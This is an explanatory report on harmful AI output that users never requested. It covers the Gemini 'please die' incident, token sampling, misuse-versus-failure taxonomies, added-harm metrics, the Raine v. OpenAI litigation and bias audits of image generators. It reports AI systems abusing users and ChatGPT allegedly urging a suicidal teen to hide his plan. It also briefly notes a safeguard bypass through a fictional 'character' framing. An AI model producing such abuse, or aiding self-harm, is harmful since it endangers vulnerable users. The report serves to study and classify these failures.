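# Harmful Output from AI Systems That No User Asked For

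## What is harmful output that no user asked for?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt, which a person types, speaks or uploads. Sometimes the output is abusive, sexual, defamatory, discriminatory or dangerous even though the person asked for nothing of the kind. A widely reported case from November 2024 involved Google's chatbot, Gemini.

### The Gemini case

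Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework on the difficulties people face as they age, with his sister Sumedha next to him, according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework*, which describes the public transcript, reports that the conversation was ordinary for around 20 questions before the threatening reply. Carroll (2024), in *Google's AI chatbot Gemini tells user to 'please die'*, describes the last prompt as a true-or-false question about the number of US households led by grandparents. A forum user, Comment105, copied out what appears to be the whole prompt. It contains two quiz items, one about children who live with a grandparent and one about whether people's social networks expand as they begin to age. The word "Listen" appears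 between them, possibly the label of an audio button on the quiz page. Nothing in the prompt asks for abuse or hints at it.

Gemini answered neither item. It produced a paragraph addressed to "you, human" that insulted the reader as worthless and ended, "You are a stain on the universe. Please die. Please." Reddy told CBS News that the message scared him for more than a day. His sister worried about what it might have done to someone who was alone and already considering self-harm.

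Google told CBS News that large language models can sometimes give "non-sensical" responses, that this response had violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs. Information Age's *Please die* reports that a spokesperson also said it appeared to be an "isolated incident" and that Google was disabling further sharing or continuation of the conversation while it investigated. Neither statement gave a technical cause, as Pplware's *Gemini insultou estudante e pediu-lhe que morresse*, a later Portuguese account, also notes. The coverage of the case includes no published findings from the investigation.

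Other people offered guesses about the cause. Some forum users suspected that somebody had manipulated the chatbot, perhaps with a hidden instruction. Reddy denied doing anything to provoke the reply, and Google did not respond to CBS News' specific questions about manipulation. There is better evidence that the exchange took place. The fact-checking site Snopes rated the claim credible on 19 November 2024, according to CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact checks. Niusha Shafiabady, a researcher in computational intelligence at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the model had produced content from the theme of the conversation, "which was negative". Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* lists a misread input, a failed filter and an anomaly in the training data as speculative explanations. Members of a Gemini forum asked Gemini itself,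 and its answer mentioned a "temporary glitch". That answer is very weak evidence, because a chatbot has no record of its own faults to draw on.

### How a language model produces a reply

A large language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

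p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and T, the temperature, is a setting that the developer or operator chooses. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole step.

Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, illustrates the idea with the phrase "peanut butter and ___". The model learns that "jelly" is more likely to come next than "shoelace". Always picking the most likely word would produce dull prose, so developers often let the system choose somewhat less likely words, such as "banana". The table gives invented figures for that example, with only four possible tokens.

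| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| jelly | 99.3% | 90% | 67.0% |
| banana | 0.6% | 7% | 18.7% |
| honey | 0.1% | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| shoelace | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

"Shoelace" turns up in about one in 1,000 draws at a temperature of 1, one in 45 at 2, and one in 800,000 at 0.5. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing, which would remove "shoelace" altogether. This is less effective against harmful passages, because they can start with words that are each fairly ordinary.

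The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose that the five tokens of a hostile opening have probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.001 (again invented figures). Their product is 0.00000002, or one in 50 million. Once the model has produced that opening, further hostility becomes much more likely, because in the text from which the model learned, more insults often follow an insult. A chance of one in 50 million is negligible for a single user, but much less so for a service with a very large number of conversations.

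Something like this may explain why Gemini drafted further messages urging death when a user replied "But I don't want to". By then the hostile paragraph was part of the text from which the model computed its next words. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* describes the exchange, which appears in screenshots that Kol Tregaskes posted on X.

Before the incident, Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* had already warned that language models are "probabilistic" and may sometimes break the company's rules, as Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported in July. Randomness explains why replies vary, but not why a death wish had any appreciable probability after a quiz question about grandparents. That probability depends on what the model learned in training and on the conversation before the question. Google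 says that Gemini drafts several versions of a reply, runs a safety check on each and ranks the remaining drafts by quality. If the system worked as described that day, the message also passed the safety check and ranked high enough to be displayed.

Image generators also rely on chance. Many are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds random noise to captioned pictures and trains a network to predict that noise, so that the software can subtract it. To make a new picture, the software uses a text encoder to convert the prompt into a list of numbers. It then starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, using the numbers to steer each step towards pictures whose captions resembled the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture. A prompt such as "a nurse at work" leaves out most details, such as the nurse's sex, age, skin colour, clothing and pose, and the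 model fills these in from patterns in its training pictures. Harmful content can enter through these details, which the user did not request.

### Stages and roles

A model's behaviour takes shape in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict or reconstruct very large amounts of collected data, much of it from the public internet. Google says that it filters this data for quality and safety, but a filter is unlikely to catch every hostile or false sentence. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples or rewards, and Google describes two forms of it for Gemini. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from excellent answers that experts wrote or reviewed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. The comparison data may include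 offensive material so that the model learns to avoid it.

Deployment puts the finished model into a product, along with a search tool that supplies documents, filters on what goes in and comes out, and usually a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. A fault at this stage can make a well-trained model produce harmful content, and good filters can hide faults left over from training.

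This report distinguishes between the developer, who trains the model, the operator, who configures it for a product, and the user, who types or speaks to it. Google is both developer and operator for the Gemini app. A bank that rents a model from a developer and turns it into a customer service assistant is an operator, and its customers are the users. The distinction matters for responsibility because the bank can change the system prompt but not what the model learned in pretraining, and the customer can change neither.

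### A definition in three conditions

Harmful output is unsolicited when the user neither asked for the harmful part nor tried to obtain it, and the system or its configuration caused it.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 publicly reported incidents, defines harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". Often nobody knows the outcome. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the report did not establish whether the advice was wrong. In such cases, the researchers coded the worst plausible result. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions of an AI incident include harm that could have happened but did not, while others exclude it. The wider definition works better for judging output, because under the narrower one the same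 message would be harmful or harmless depending on who read it. The message sent to Reddy, for example, would count as less harmful because his sister was in the room.

Harmful output counts as unrequested when the user did not ask for the harmful part, even if they asked for the rest. Someone who asks for a short biography of a local politician wants facts, so an invented fraud conviction is unrequested. A violent scene written for a novelist who asked for one does not count. The clearest cases start from a neutral prompt, one that neither asks for harmful content nor hints at it, such as Reddy's quiz questions. Prompts that touch on a dark subject without asking for anything harmful are harder to classify and need separate tests.

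The definition requires a cause in the system, so it excludes the many incidents in which a person deliberately uses a generator to do harm. Li and colleagues found malicious use, such as fraud with faked voices or videos, in 198 of their incidents. They found hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, in 56. These figures cover only what people report, and the researchers warn that people probably report sensational deepfakes more often than flaws in a product's design. An incident can meet the definition even if the system was not its only cause. When a chatbot's invented material ended up in court, Li and colleagues recorded both the hallucination and the user's failure to check it. Such a case still qualifies because the user had not asked for falsehoods.

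The AI Incident Database, a public repository of reported AI harms, classifies the Gemini event similarly in *Incident 845*. It lists the AI as the main cause, the harm as unintentional and the timing as after deployment. Software assigned these labels from the reports, so they add no evidence about the mechanism. "After deployment" refers to when the harm occurred, and the fault behind it may well date from training.

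People sometimes call this kind of output autonomous, which means only that nobody requested it and doesn't imply that the model has a wish or purpose. A model trained on human writing can produce words of contempt as readily as words of condolence. The Gemini message, for example, reads like contempt for humanity, and PC Gamer half-jokingly described it that way. Google similarly says that its chatbot may seem to express love or sadness because it was trained on the words people use to describe their experience.

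### The main kinds of harm

The examples below are hypothetical, except for the Gemini message and the advice about rocks.

- Abuse and threats: Gemini tells a student who is doing his homework to die.
- Sexual content: a user uploads a holiday photograph to brighten the colours, and the editing tool returns her undressed.
- Violence: a request for a bedtime story yields a detailed mutilation.
- Defamation: a chatbot asked about a schoolteacher's career adds an arrest that never happened.
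- Discrimination: an assistant that drafts references describes male candidates as leaders and equally qualified women as pleasant.
- Dangerous advice: Google's AI search feature recommended eating "at least one small rock per day" for vitamins and minerals, as CBS News recounts.
- Exposure of private information: a model completes a form letter with a real stranger's home address.

Companies draw up such lists differently. Google's guidelines for Gemini cover most of these kinds and list threats to child safety separately. Their rule on false statements mentions damage to health, safety or finances but not reputation. The schoolteacher's invented arrest would therefore not fit neatly under any heading, even though she could lose a job because of it. She might also never have used a chatbot. In the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, most of the harm fell on people who had not used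 the system, though hallucination was the most frequent source of harm to people and organisations that dealt with it directly.

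## How is it told apart from misuse?

Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to obtain or spread harmful content. Fraud with a cloned voice is clearly misuse and Reddy's quiz question clearly is not, but many cases fall in between. A user may ask a leading question, pass off a request as fiction, or ask for something mildly unpleasant and receive something much worse. The operator may also have written an instruction that the user never saw.

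### Three classifications

The AI Risk Repository is a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the repository's causal taxonomy, which has three fields. "Entity" records whether an AI system or a human caused the risk through a decision or action. "Intent" records whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. "Timing" records whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each field also has an "other" option for unclear cases. Fraud with a cloned voice counts as human, intentional and post-deployment. The AI Incident Database's labels for the Gemini message differ from these in entity and intent.

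The scheme works less well when a person and a system both contribute to the harm. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for unflattering facts about a neighbour and it invents a criminal conviction. A coder then has to choose the user or the model as the cause, or fall back on "other". The definition of intent also doesn't specify whose goal counts. If an operator sets up a chatbot to be rude and it insults a customer, only the operator expected that outcome. Timing rarely helps distinguish misuse from unsolicited output, because both are usually discovered after deployment. Li and colleagues, who drew on the taxonomy for their coding, describe its causal factors as coarse-grained.

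*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts incidents by how the harm came about. Hoffmann, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), derived six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database. The first three below involve an intention to do harm.

- Harm by design: a developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that undresses people in photographs.
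- AI misuse: a user does harm with a system that its developer did not intend for that.
- Attacks on AI systems: someone interferes with a system, for example with a prompt that gets round its safeguards.
- AI failures: the system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased output.
- Failures of human oversight: a person who should check the system misses a fault or does not overrule it.
- Integration harm: the system works as intended but does damage in its setting. Scheduling software at Starbucks, for example, left staff with unpredictable hours.

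Most unsolicited harmful output counts as an AI failure in this scheme, and Hoffmann's examples include generative systems that threatened users. To check the categories, Hoffmann applied them to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was the most common mechanism, found in 89 of them. For another 48, Hoffmann had too little information to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one for harmful use.

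Hoffmann acknowledges that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle. When a companion chatbot makes sexual remarks to lonely people, the remarks may be an unforeseen side effect of a design meant to be affectionate, or the chatbot's makers may have expected them and not cared. Outsiders can seldom see how a company made such decisions, so Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. The six mechanisms also do not take into account what the user wanted. A chatbot built to abuse its visitors counts as harm by design, even though the visitors did not ask for the abuse.

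Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a distinction closer to the everyday sense of "nobody asked for it". In its constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, it separates instructed behaviour, which an operator or user explicitly requests, from uninstructed behaviour, which rests on the model's own judgement. Anthropic holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard. It gives the example of a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's instructions.

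This guidance is for a model and does not settle how to classify an incident afterwards. The word "explicitly" is hard to apply. A user who asks for a brutal roast of his brother has asked for insults, but probably not for a joke about the brother's dead child. The same paragraph can therefore contain both instructed and uninstructed content. Operators' requests also count as instructions, so a reply can be instructed even if the user didn't ask for it.

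### Added harm

Research on machine translation offers a way to measure harm that the user didn't ask for. Researchers call toxic language "added toxicity" when it appears in a translation but not in the source sentence. If someone writes "my neighbour is loud" in Spanish and the English version contains a slur, the system has added toxicity. A faithful translation of a sentence that already contained the slur adds none.

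The same idea extends to other systems and to other kinds of harm:

added harm = harm(output) − harm(input),

where harm() is a score from 0 to 1 that human raters or a classifier, a model that labels content, assign to a piece of text or an image. The scores in the table are invented, and they imitate a simple classifier that reacts to hostile or disturbing language.

| Input | Output | harm(input) | harm(output) | Added harm |
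|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz question about grandparents | Message telling the user to die | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Insult to translate | The same insult in English | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Polite request for a racist joke | Racist joke | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| User's account of a violent partner | Reply that blames her for the violence | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Question about a teacher's career | Biography with an invented arrest | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

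Only the first two results are sensible. The racist joke gets a high score for added harm although the user asked for it. The cruel reply to the abused woman gets a score below zero because her own message contains so much violence. The invented arrest gets a score near zero because the sentence is calmly worded and only someone who knows the facts can tell that it is defamatory.

Subtraction suits translation because a translation should have the same content as its source, but a chatbot's answer is supposed to differ from the question. For chatbots, the input score must therefore measure the harm the user requests, however polite or distressing the wording, and the output score must account for whether the claims are true. With those changes, the joke's score falls to about zero, and the scores of the other two replies rise well above it. But somebody must first decide what the user was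 requesting, which is often the point in dispute.

### A counterfactual test

Investigators can replace some of that guesswork with an experiment. They can remove the part of the prompt that may have invited the harmful output, run the original and shortened versions many times, and compare how often each produces harm. Because replies vary by chance, a single harmless reply to the shortened prompt proves very little.

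Suppose a chatbot invents an arrest in a biography of a head teacher with a clean record. The table shows three prompts that might have led to this, with hypothetical results from 1,000 runs of each version.

| Prompt | Arrests invented, full prompt | Arrests invented, suspect part removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Summarise her career." | 2% | 2% (nothing to remove) | 0 points |
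| Leading: "Summarise her career, including any trouble with the police." | 24% | 2% | 22 points |
| Explicit: "Summarise her career and make up an arrest for fraud." | 90% | 2% | 88 points |

With the neutral prompt, the whole 2% comes from the system. With the explicit prompt, 88 of the 90 percentage points depend on the user's request, so a false arrest in that conversation almost certainly appears because the user wanted it. Chance variation is small at this scale, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way on the difference for the leading prompt.

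In the leading prompt, the phrase about the police made the system 12 times as likely to invent an arrest, so it was an important cause. The falsehood was still unsolicited, because the user asked for any trouble that had really occurred, and a reliable system would have answered that it knew of none. The test measures how much the wording contributed, but a person has to read the prompt to judge whether the wording amounted to a request.

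For the same reason, the test can mislead when a user hints at harm without knowing it. For example, a father might ask an image generator for a football shirt with the number 88, his son's squad number, and the generator might add a swastika because neo-Nazis use 88 as a code. If changing the number to 87 made the swastika disappear, the test would attribute the entire effect to his prompt, although he didn't want the symbol or know of the connection.

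An instruction from the operator causes the opposite problem. If the system prompt tells a chatbot to mock its customers, deleting the customer's words will make little difference, and the investigator may conclude that the model is abusive by nature. Varying the system prompt as well would prevent this mistake, but usually only the operator and the developer can do that. Outsiders could not have run that test for the incidents in which xAI blamed faulty instructions for the output of its chatbot, Grok.

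Two phrases that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. If removing either one eliminates the harm, each appears to be responsible for all of it. Some failures are too rare to reproduce. If a hostile reply has a probability of one in 50 million, an investigator would need about 150 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At that rate, an investigator who reran the quiz question a few thousand times would learn little about why Gemini told a student to die.

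The test also requires the full conversation and the same version of the model, and companies change their models often. Sometimes there is no record of the prompt. This is a particular problem with agents (models that take actions through software tools), because people may have directed some of the posts that agents appear to have written on their own.

### The study of 499 incidents

Li and colleagues could not rerun anything, so they worked from public reports. They took incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository, because people review the submissions to both. They left out the OECD's collection because software compiles it. They kept only the incidents in which generative AI was at fault.

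Two of the researchers practised coding on a random tenth of the incidents. They then coded the rest separately and met periodically to settle every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two harms, up to two groups of people harmed, and every contributing failure from a list of 14 "failure modes". The table lists the modes most relevant here.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Share of 499 | Did the user want the harm? |
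|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% | Yes |
| Hallucination | 56 | 11% | Usually not |
| Breach of contextual norms, such as gibberish | 36 | 7% | Usually not |
| Poor training data | 25 | 5% | Usually not |
| Weakness against adversarial prompts | 19 | 4% | Usually |
| Failure of safety guardrails | 13 | 3% | Either |

The last column is an interpretation, because the researchers did not code what each user asked for. Malicious use was the most common failure mode for images, audio and video. Hallucination was common in text, which accounted for 219 of the incidents.

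One incident can have several codes, and the counts for all 14 modes add up to 557, so the codes give only a range for how much harm originates in the system. Hallucination, breach of norms, poor training data and guardrail failure together received 130 codes. These would cover 26% of the sample if no incident had more than one of them, and 11% if they overlapped as much as possible. Even that range is only a rough guide to unsolicited output, because a guardrail can fail when a user is trying hard to obtain something harmful, and a chatbot that produces gibberish may only annoy people.

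The proportions also depend on what gets reported. Both repositories define an incident as a single event, so they are likely to miss harms that build up slowly, such as thousands of job references that each describe a woman a little less favourably. Companies have little incentive to publish the faults they find in testing, and a user who receives one vile reply may not report it. These gaps would lower the count of unsolicited harm more than the count of fraud, because fraud leaves a victim with a reason to complain.

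In Hoffmann's sample, by contrast, AI failures are more common than any other mechanism. The main reason is probably that the sample covers all kinds of AI, so its failures include wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition and crashes involving driver-assistance software. Li and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar difference between their results and those of an earlier study of 639 AI incidents. Neither set of figures can show how often ordinary conversations go wrong, because neither includes the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

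### Raine v. OpenAI

A court may have to distinguish misuse from a faulty product in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, later discussed suicidal thoughts with it, and died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that they accuse the defendants of distributing a defective product and failing to warn parents of known dangers. They allege that the chatbot encouraged their son to kill himself and helped him with the method.

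OpenAI responded in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that, if anything could count as a cause, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted from NBC News in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). The company pointed out that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. According to Orlins, a New York public defender who sides with the family and writes the newsletter *Objection*, OpenAI also argued that Adam was under 18 and had no parental consent, that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he had got round its safeguards by saying he was "building a character" for a story.

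The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". He said OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its rules by "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI's phrase combines several things. A breach of the terms of service is weak evidence of misuse in the ordinary sense, since a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT for algebra without his parents' consent would also have broken them. The story about a character is more relevant, because a user who disguises a request is trying to get something he expects the system to refuse. Whether the use was unforeseeable is a separate question. According to the complaint, as Orlins reports it, OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If that is right, it will be hard to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable.

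It helps to judge the replies one at a time. When Adam asked about methods, he was requesting harmful information, though that does not mean the system should have supplied it. In another exchange described in the complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his family would find it and stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly told him not to and to keep the plan secret. He had not asked for that advice, so if the complaint is accurate, the reply was unsolicited harmful output, even though he also requested harmful information elsewhere in the conversation.

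The parents also say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This count is at best a crude measure of added harm, because messages that point a user to a crisis line often mention suicide too, and some of the 1,275 mentions may have come from such messages. A fair measure would score each reply against the message before it. Outsiders cannot do this because the chat logs OpenAI cites in its filing are under seal.

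A user's misuse does not necessarily rule out a claim against the developer, especially when the victim is someone else. Hindustan Times describes a suit against OpenAI by a man who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. If his account is true, his wife was the one who misused the system.

The Raine case is now one of 12 coordinated California suits against OpenAI, listed in San Francisco Superior Court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Lawyers requested coordination in November 2025, and the court heard the request on 30 January 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted it and paused the cases until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state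 court*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, an organisation on the plaintiffs' side, explains in its *Case Update* that the cases raise common questions of law and fact.

*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports that 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. In one of the newer suits, the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib claims more directly that the harm was unsolicited. He alleges that ChatGPT began making dark, unprompted statements about existence after his son mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. He also alleges that Mathias later asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, so the order of events will matter here too.

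KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from product liability law and its stricter standards. The families say that the company chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this choice is a product defect.

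## How does biased training data produce it?

Training data is the obvious place to look for the source of a harmful reply. The link is easiest to see in generated pictures of people. A prompt such as "a person" doesn't specify sex, age or skin colour, so the system supplies these details.

### Audits from 2026

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each generated 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four neutral prompts, 3,200 in all, and face-analysis software labelled the people in them. The software labelled 96% of the people white, and it labelled none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's pictures Black or Asian. The proportions of men and women differed sharply between the two models (see table).

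| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Balestri could not inspect the inside of either model, so could not trace these defaults to their source. But since the defaults point in opposite directions, they cannot both simply reflect how often men and women appear on the web. The companies' choice of data, or something the companies did later, must also matter.

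Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, examined whether the problem fades as models improve. They prompted four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download, for pictures of people in 20 occupations, using five neutral wordings and 20 pictures per wording. Of the 8,000 pictures, 76% showed men, although women's share of the US workforce averages about 50% across the 20 occupations. The proportion of men was 77% in the oldest model, 81% in the third, SDXL, and 70% in the newest, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

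The gap was wide even in occupations without a strong male majority. Women hold 48% of US science jobs but appeared in 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists, depending on the model. Most American social workers are women, yet the three older models showed men more than 70% of the time. The newest model's pictures of social workers and teachers were split nearly evenly between men and women, but 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 80% to 88% in the older models. Software labelled the sexes here too. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with the software on 48, which is a small check but enough for differences this large. In another 100 pictures, covering five heavily stereotyped occupations, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed men 69% of the time, compared with 85% for the Stable Diffusion models.

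The harm is in the pattern of showing scientists as men, not in any single picture. A user who makes one picture cannot see that pattern, and an incident database is unlikely to record it.

Video generators have similar tendencies. Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, produced 3,660 short clips with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They compared the clips using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts each picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. Each clip of a person received a score: its average similarity to a set of pleasant clips minus its average similarity to a set of unpleasant ones. The researchers then compared two groups of people, X and Y:

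d = (mean score of X − mean score of Y) / standard deviation of all the scores.

The effect size d was 1.13 for European Americans over African Americans and 1.07 for women over men, both large by convention (above 0.8). Across 17 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with men in the clips correlated at 0.93 with men's actual share of the jobs.

CLIP also learned from web pictures and has its own biases, so part of the measured racial difference may come from CLIP. Sun and colleagues found that its pleasantness scores closely matched people's ratings of ten broad categories of picture, but this does not rule out racial bias. When they added an instruction to avoid bias, the clips shifted towards women and Black people whichever way they had leaned before. This made the clips of janitors and postal workers more stereotyped, because Sora already associated those jobs with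 Black people.

### From collected data to output

In pretraining, an image generator processes a very large number of captioned pictures. After each batch, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model reconstructs those pictures better from their captions. Frequent patterns therefore affect the model more than rare ones. If 90 out of 100 pictures captioned "engineer" show men, most of the adjustments strengthen the link between that word and male faces.

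*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports such frequencies for a real training set, a public collection of about 400 million web pictures with their captions. The researchers used software to find people in the pictures and label almost 200 million of these people by apparent sex and race. The software labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. It labeled about 28% as White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. For more than half, it found no clear sign of race.

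A model also learns which things occur together. Girrbach and colleagues collected all the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words connected with crime, and compared each group's share of them with its usual share:

relative change = (share among crime captions − usual share) / usual share.

In images whose captions contained a crime word, men appeared 57% more often than expected, Black people 51% more often, and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often, or about three times as often as expected. White people appeared 22% less often. A caption with a crime word may describe a victim, a detective or an actor, but a model that learns only from which words and faces occur together has little way to tell these apart.

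These patterns have most effect when the prompt leaves something open. If a prompt says "a female engineer", the word "female" largely settles the matter. If it says only "an engineer", the model has to fill in the sex, and in the simplest case its chance of drawing a woman approaches

p(woman | "engineer") = "engineer" pictures that show a woman / all "engineer" pictures.

A user who asks for a picture of a man from a particular country may get a man with a gun, because the training pictures from that country often came from war reporting.

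Language models learn which words tend to follow others in their training text. If insults often follow the name of a nationality in that text, the name alone makes the model more likely to produce an insult, even in a sentence that began politely.

Collecting more data does not necessarily reduce the proportion of harmful material. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, a later collection of about two billion pictures, and found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection.

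### Bias amplification

A model may exaggerate the patterns in its data as well as copy them. Bias amplification is the difference between the two:

bias amplification = share of a trait in the output − its share in the training data.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) gives the example of engineers. Men made up 75% of the people in training pictures whose captions mentioned an engineer, and 90% of those in the pictures that Stable Diffusion produced, an amplification of 15 percentage points.

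But the answer depends on which training pictures you count. The next table divides 100 training pictures of engineers by their captions. The percentages are from Seshadri and colleagues, and they imply the even split between the two kinds of caption.

| Caption | Pictures | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the person's sex | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Does not state it | 50 | 5 | 10% |
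| All captions | 100 | 25 | 25% |

People tend to mention a person's sex in a caption when it is unexpected. In training pictures of mechanics, captions stated the person's sex for 68% of the women but only 30% of the men. A prompt that says just "engineer" resembles the captions in the second row, where 90% of the people are men. Measured against that row, the amplification is 90 − 90 = 0.

The researchers repeated the comparison for 62 occupations, with four prompts and 500 pictures for each combination. They measured how far each share lay from 50%, so that exaggeration towards either sex would count. The average amplification was 12.6 points when they used all the captions that mentioned the occupation. It fell to 8.7 when they left out captions that stated the sex, and to 4.4 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts,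 it was 0.7. This last figure understates the amplification, because many of those captions stated the sex. For the captions that did not, the figure was 2.1.

Most of the apparent exaggeration comes from the way people write captions, which is part of the data, and a smaller part remains unexplained. Whatever the cause, a user who types "engineer" still gets nine men out of ten. Gupta and Brown measured a different gap, between the pictures and the US workforce. A model that copied its training data perfectly would still show that gap if the web had too few pictures of women scientists.

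### Toxic text from ordinary prompts

In the classic study of text, *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 English sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue the first half. They scored both the openings and the continuations with Perspective, a classifier that estimates the probability that people would find a comment rude or disrespectful enough to leave a discussion. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic, and about 77,000 of the openings scored below that.

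Since a model's replies vary by chance, the researchers generated 25 continuations for each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. They recorded the worst score for each prompt and averaged it over the prompts:

expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of max(t₁, t₂, …, t₂₅),

where t₁ to t₂₅ are the scores of the continuations. They also counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. The table gives the results for the prompts that were not toxic.

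| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | At least one toxic continuation in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% |
| CTRL | 0.52 | 50% |
| CTRL, set to write like Wikipedia | 0.49 | 44% |

These figures are for the worst of 25 attempts. If every prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 48% would mean a chance of about 2.6% per continuation, because 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ is about 0.48. Some prompts are riskier than others, so the true average must be higher, but the figures do not show by how much.

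Some of these prompts were also not neutral in the sense used here. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences that contained toxic text, so a harmless first half often came from a sentence with a toxic second half. Some of the innocent-looking prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which invites an insult. Perspective also tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or is written in African American English, and its scores for GPT-2's output matched the researchers' own judgements only moderately well. Still, the models produced toxic text even without a prompt. Among 100 unprompted passages from GPT-2, the most toxic had an expected score of 0.65.

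The models in that study were pretrained but did not get the fine-tuning that chatbots now receive. They continued a sentence as a web page might, whereas a chatbot has learned from examples and ratings to answer politely. The figures therefore do not show how often current chatbots abuse their users (see the section on detection). Pretraining on a larger scale did not remove the problem. *GLaM* (2021) tested a later pretrained model on the same prompts and found that more toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations, with the two levels closely matched. Even when the prompt had low toxicity, most reviewers would very likely consider some of the continuations toxic.

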